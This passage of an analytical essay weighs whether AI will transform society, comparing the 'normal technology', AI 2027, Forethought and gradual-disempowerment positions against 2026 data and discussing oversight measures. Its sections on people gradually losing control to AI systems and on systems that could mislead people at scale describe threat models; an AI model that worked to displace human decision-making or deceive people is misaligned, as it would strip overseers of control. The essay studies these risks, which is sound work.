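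They want standards early but warn that premature ones can do as much damage as proprietary systems. They propose a few layers, such as identity, communication and shared meaning, with fixed boundaries so that engineers can replace one layer without touching the others. This worked for the internet, but it is hard to know where the boundaries should go. In their example, a drone sends a structured message giving the probability of a wildfire and where it is heading. If later models do better by exchanging video or plain language, engineers will be stuck with the agreed vocabulary.

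### Who controls the loop

| Case | Did the system act on what it sensed? | Did one operator control it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's smart meters | Rarely | No | Automatic readings, many faults |
| Smart thermostats | Yes | No, residents overrode it | No clear saving |
| Pittsburgh's traffic lights | Yes | Yes | Journeys about a quarter shorter |
| Quayside | Planned | No | Cancelled |
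| Cruise | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Waymo | Yes, with remote help | Mostly | Taxis without drivers |

The cases with a closed loop and a single operator generally did better, but Cruise had both and failed. Pittsburgh's traffic lights and the car-charging service that Octopus Energy runs from its own platform also had both, but they remained incremental advances. Waymo took over more of the job than the traffic lights did, because its system replaced the driver and better lights don't. Six hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, and a single operator's control may partly result from success, since a company with a working system finds it easier to keep others out.

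A company also need not control every part of a driverless car service. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, repeats Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet, which add up to more than 3,600 cars. About 500 of them are in Austin and Atlanta, where passengers book through Uber but Waymo still controls the driving.

Morabito and Tatipamula expect cities in which vehicles from many makers negotiate routes with one another and with the traffic lights. Waymo's cars instead observe other vehicles and predict their movements, and they detect the state of traffic lights visually.

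## Whether the change would reach the whole of society

The fourth premise is that the effect is large enough to change society. A new kind of system is not enough by itself, since a city can have driverless taxis and remain much the same. Either the economy's growth rate would have to change permanently, or decision-making power would have to move away from those who hold it now.

A one-off gain in output raises growth only temporarily. If AI raised American output by 10% over ten years, growth would run about one percentage point higher for that decade and then fall back. People who expect explosive growth often mean that the world economy would grow by 30% a year or more, doubling in under three years instead of the roughly 23 it takes at today's rate of about 3%.

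Control over major decisions could pass from people to software without faster economic growth. If software set most wages, loans and public budgets, and people could no longer overrule it in practice, society would run by different rules.

The main positions on whether either will happen are about AI in general. Sensors and platforms matter to the dispute because AI needs them to learn from the physical world and act on it.

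### Decades to absorb

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting a small effect. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and firms then adopt the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole process will take decades, as it did with electric motors in factories.

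Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, split adoption further into people learning to use a tool, which takes time but is fairly predictable, and organisations, laws and professions changing around it, which is much less predictable. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

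Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the spread of AI feels much faster than this, and they no longer attribute the feeling to bias. Internet access reached people gradually, as prices fell, whereas a new AI model becomes available to everyone at once, and each person then decides whether to use it.

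The other camps reject the premise that the main limits lie outside the AI system, in customers, regulators and slow physical trials, and that even an AI able to redesign itself therefore couldn't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement, and that they would then probably be completely wrong.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention. His example is self-driving cars. A reader of a later essay objected that the world is already full of sensors and deployed AI systems that could supply this experience. That is true of driving, where Waymo's cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, but much less true of burning buildings, or of any work that nobody has yet fitted with sensors.

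### Workers that can be copied

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing its makers. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would be capable enough to make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Forethought's work on industrial explosions applies the same reasoning to factories and robots.

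The economic argument starts from a limit on labor. A country can build more factories but can't quickly produce more workers, who need years of training and can each do only one job at a time. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* adds a threshold, the point at which machines adapt faster than people. When machines have taken over one job, people have been able to move to another because they adapted faster than the machines did. AI could become the first technology to cross that threshold.

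The essay illustrates the point with ten thousand robots that land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and double their numbers every year, reaching 10 million by 2065. They then double every six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion, with as many digital minds doing research. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the location. The essay chooses Ceres because it has no permit requirements or workers who fear for their jobs. On Earth, where those obstacles remain, the argument is weaker. The essay's writer doubts that AI will transform the world in the next few years but expects the threshold within decades. A reader also pointed out that world output has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate since 1950, although the essay treats growth as still accelerating.

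The disputed premise is that enough skilled workers, human or artificial, can quickly get round any other shortage. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides the argument for explosive change into two claims. The first is that automating AI research would quickly make AI vastly better, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that such AI could build nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, but almost nobody has worked out how hard these are to build.

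Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimate the time needed. The only public example it knows of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double within weeks. Such estimates can work, as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI grants that it chose successful examples and that the record might look far worse with all the failures included.

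### Which change comes first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks what happens before any superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human experts, arrives. It describes three possible paths:

- Silent intelligence explosion: AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.
- Turbocharged economy: AI speeds up growth and research in many sectors first. Societies learn to handle AI agents by trial and error, while many people lose their jobs and a few grow extremely rich.
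- Epistemics first: AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. They could then see dangers earlier, or the same systems could mislead them on a large scale.

Forethought would prepare differently for each path. On the silent path, it would get ready to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. On the economic path, it would write legal rules for AI agents and try to keep power balanced among people. If better tools for reasoning come first, ambitious international agreements might become feasible, so it would lay the groundwork for them now. Forethought also thinks people can change the order, for instance by investing early in tools that help governments coordinate.

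This view assumes that the earlier changes will have time to alter the later ones. Someone who expects a very fast intelligence explosion would say that nothing else will have time to spread. Forethought answers that today's systems already seem close to transforming some areas and that large jumps in technology are rare. Historical counts support the claim that jumps are rare, but a change can be very quick without a jump. Narayanan and Kapoor object from the other side, because they think working out concrete scenarios of the distant future makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence.

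### Influence lost in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by any machine. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people, and that this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people. For example, consumers in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their work. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

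If AI becomes better and cheaper at most work, firms and governments need people less. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI harder to do without. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy.

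Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. The whole sequence would still pass the reversal test, because people without economic power would find it hard to regain control.

In the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the premise that resistance would fail, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that the society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies have unions, elections and conflicts that push back. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that companies which profit from AI would use their wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. That is a real mechanism, but their argument depends on the companies overcoming this resistance most of the time.

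Jedlička expects a different kind of break. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a society might go through an upheaval because people expect superintelligence, before anyone has built it.

### How 2026 compares

The table lists what each position implies for the end of 2026 and what evidence would count against it. Only *AI 2027* gives a detailed, dated scenario, which means much of the table is inference.

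| Position | Expected by now | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Strong models, wide casual use, few reorganised firms | Large effects on output or jobs within a few years |
| Explosive change | Faster AI research, an almost unchanged economy | Research that stops speeding up for years |
| Ordered change | One or two fields transformed well before the rest | Little change anywhere until superintelligence |
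| Gradual loss of control | Healthy statistics, more decisions left to AI | Institutions regularly taking decisions back |

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

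In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This fits slow absorption, but the measure counts companies regardless of how much they gain. A company whose gain grows from 0.1% of profit to 5% counts once in both years. Gains could therefore be growing within the same third of companies.

The productivity figures are small because AI assists only a small share of work. Narayanan's slides give an early estimate that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour with AI produces a quarter more than an hour without it. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting about 5.7% of work, which at the same rate adds about 1.4% to productivity. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT appeared,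 the gain is less than half a point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

Employment has barely moved either. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%. Goldman Sachs, in the same *Fortune* article, counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off well over 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has lifted construction employment 319,000 above its trend. AI could also do damage by leading firms to hire fewer graduates, which layoff counts would miss, and hiring has stalled.

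Forecasts of AI's abilities were much too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
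| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd says he was wrong partly because he thought the faster progress since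 2024 might be temporary.

But most forecasters also said that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a similar split in a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He predicted the technology of the following years remarkably well but its social effects badly. The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim that AI's abilities can advance quickly while society changes slowly.

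Flat profits in 2026 do not separate this camp from its main opponents, though, because both predicted them. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the two camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything top human workers can do, faster and more cheaply. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. The *AI 2027* members put their median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

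Other parts of that agreement are already out of date. The two camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that research would not speed up dramatically before strong AGI. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, though people still chose most of them, so whether it worked independently is debatable. METR had also found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both camps underestimated the pace of progress, but the error weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position more, because in 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement and named self-improvement as the development most likely to prove them wrong.

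Revenue may soon be a clearer test. A rate of $100 billion a year is about a third of 1% of American GDP. If it tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by mid-2029, nearly a tenth of GDP and too much for statisticians to miss. If society takes decades to absorb the change, revenue growth would have to slow well before then.

GDP may miss some of the largest changes. Epoch AI points out that even if world GDP rose a hundredfold, we could not tell from that figure whether AI could build a new bioweapon or whether people had settled other stars. GDP also weights each product by what people spend on it. If AI made software a thousand times more plentiful and its price collapsed, software would become a small part of spending, and further improvements would barely raise GDP. Epoch AI also quotes the view that GDP growth could fall under full automation. Ukraine's drones are a current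 example of a large change that GDP misses, since they have changed how a large war is fought while adding very little to world output.

The drones are also relevant to the order in which transformations happen, because Forethought lists cheap offensive equipment as a possible early one. Mathematics and AI research have changed quickly too, but the general economy has not. This makes 2026 look more like the silent path, which Forethought considers unusually dangerous, than the turbocharged one, though one year of data isn't enough to tell which path this is.

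There is little good evidence on gradual loss of control, because few statistics record who makes decisions. Labour's share of income is one possible indicator, but by some measures the American share has drifted down since about 2000, long before modern AI, so a further fall would be hard to interpret. Institutions have taken decisions back in isolated cases. California barred Waymo's taxis from freeways in November 2026, the kind of resistance Jedlička expects. But this was a safety ruling against one company, which is easier to make than a ruling against software that a whole industry relies on.

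### Preparing before anyone knows

Long-term planners who can't tell which future is coming usually look for measures that do reasonably well in all of them. They take the more expensive measures only if a signal chosen in advance appears.

In the joint essay by the two camps, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for companies secretly automating their research. These measures also make sense if change comes in stages, or if people lose influence gradually, because each one helps people see what AI systems are doing and correct it.

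Both camps generally recommend letting AI spread through the economy, partly because people learn from using it. That recommendation fails if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, unrestricted spread is how people lose their influence. A planner could keep the recommendation on the condition that people retain the skills and the legal right to take jobs back from AI. For example, a city could allow predictive exit signs and still require as many staircases as before. The staircases take up floor space, but they are useful whether the signs turn out to be a minor improvement or the start of something larger.

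A halt to advanced AI development might be the most important measure if an intelligence explosion is near. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, such drastic measures would make things much worse. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted.

How much is lost by waiting depends mostly on how long a measure takes to put in place. Suppose a government needs three years to train a team of inspectors, at a cost of 1 unit, and the team would prevent a loss of 30 units if AI progress got out of control. If clear proof comes five years before the danger, nothing is lost by waiting. If it comes one year before, the team would not be ready in time and the whole benefit is lost. Hiring the inspectors now is therefore worthwhile if the chance of danger with short warning is above 1 in 30, or about 3%. A halt that prevented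 the same loss but cost 20 units would need a chance above two in three, so the same uncertainty can justify hiring the inspectors but not the halt.

Early action has its own risks, such as locking in a poor standard. Waiting has value when better information is on its way and the decision, unlike hiring inspectors, would be hard to undo.

Forethought gives another reason to start with the nearest changes. People can work on later problems later, possibly with a great deal of AI help, but only people alive now can shape the first transformations. Forethought makes an exception for preparations that take a long time.

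It may also take a long time to tell whether the change will reach the whole of society. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economies with very different eventual outcomes looked alike for 75 years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Under gradual loss of control, the usual economic statistics could look healthy until people had little power left to act on them.

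For this reason both camps have worked on advance signals. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their agent leaderboard into a warning system that reports when AI agents cross thresholds for real-world effects in particular fields. Anthropic already has a threshold in its safety policy. The company would meet it if AI progress ran at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI's own research work plausibly explained the difference. Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has met the threshold, while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it in its filing to go public. Because METR's report is redacted in places, outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, and governments have little to act on when only the company can read the signal.
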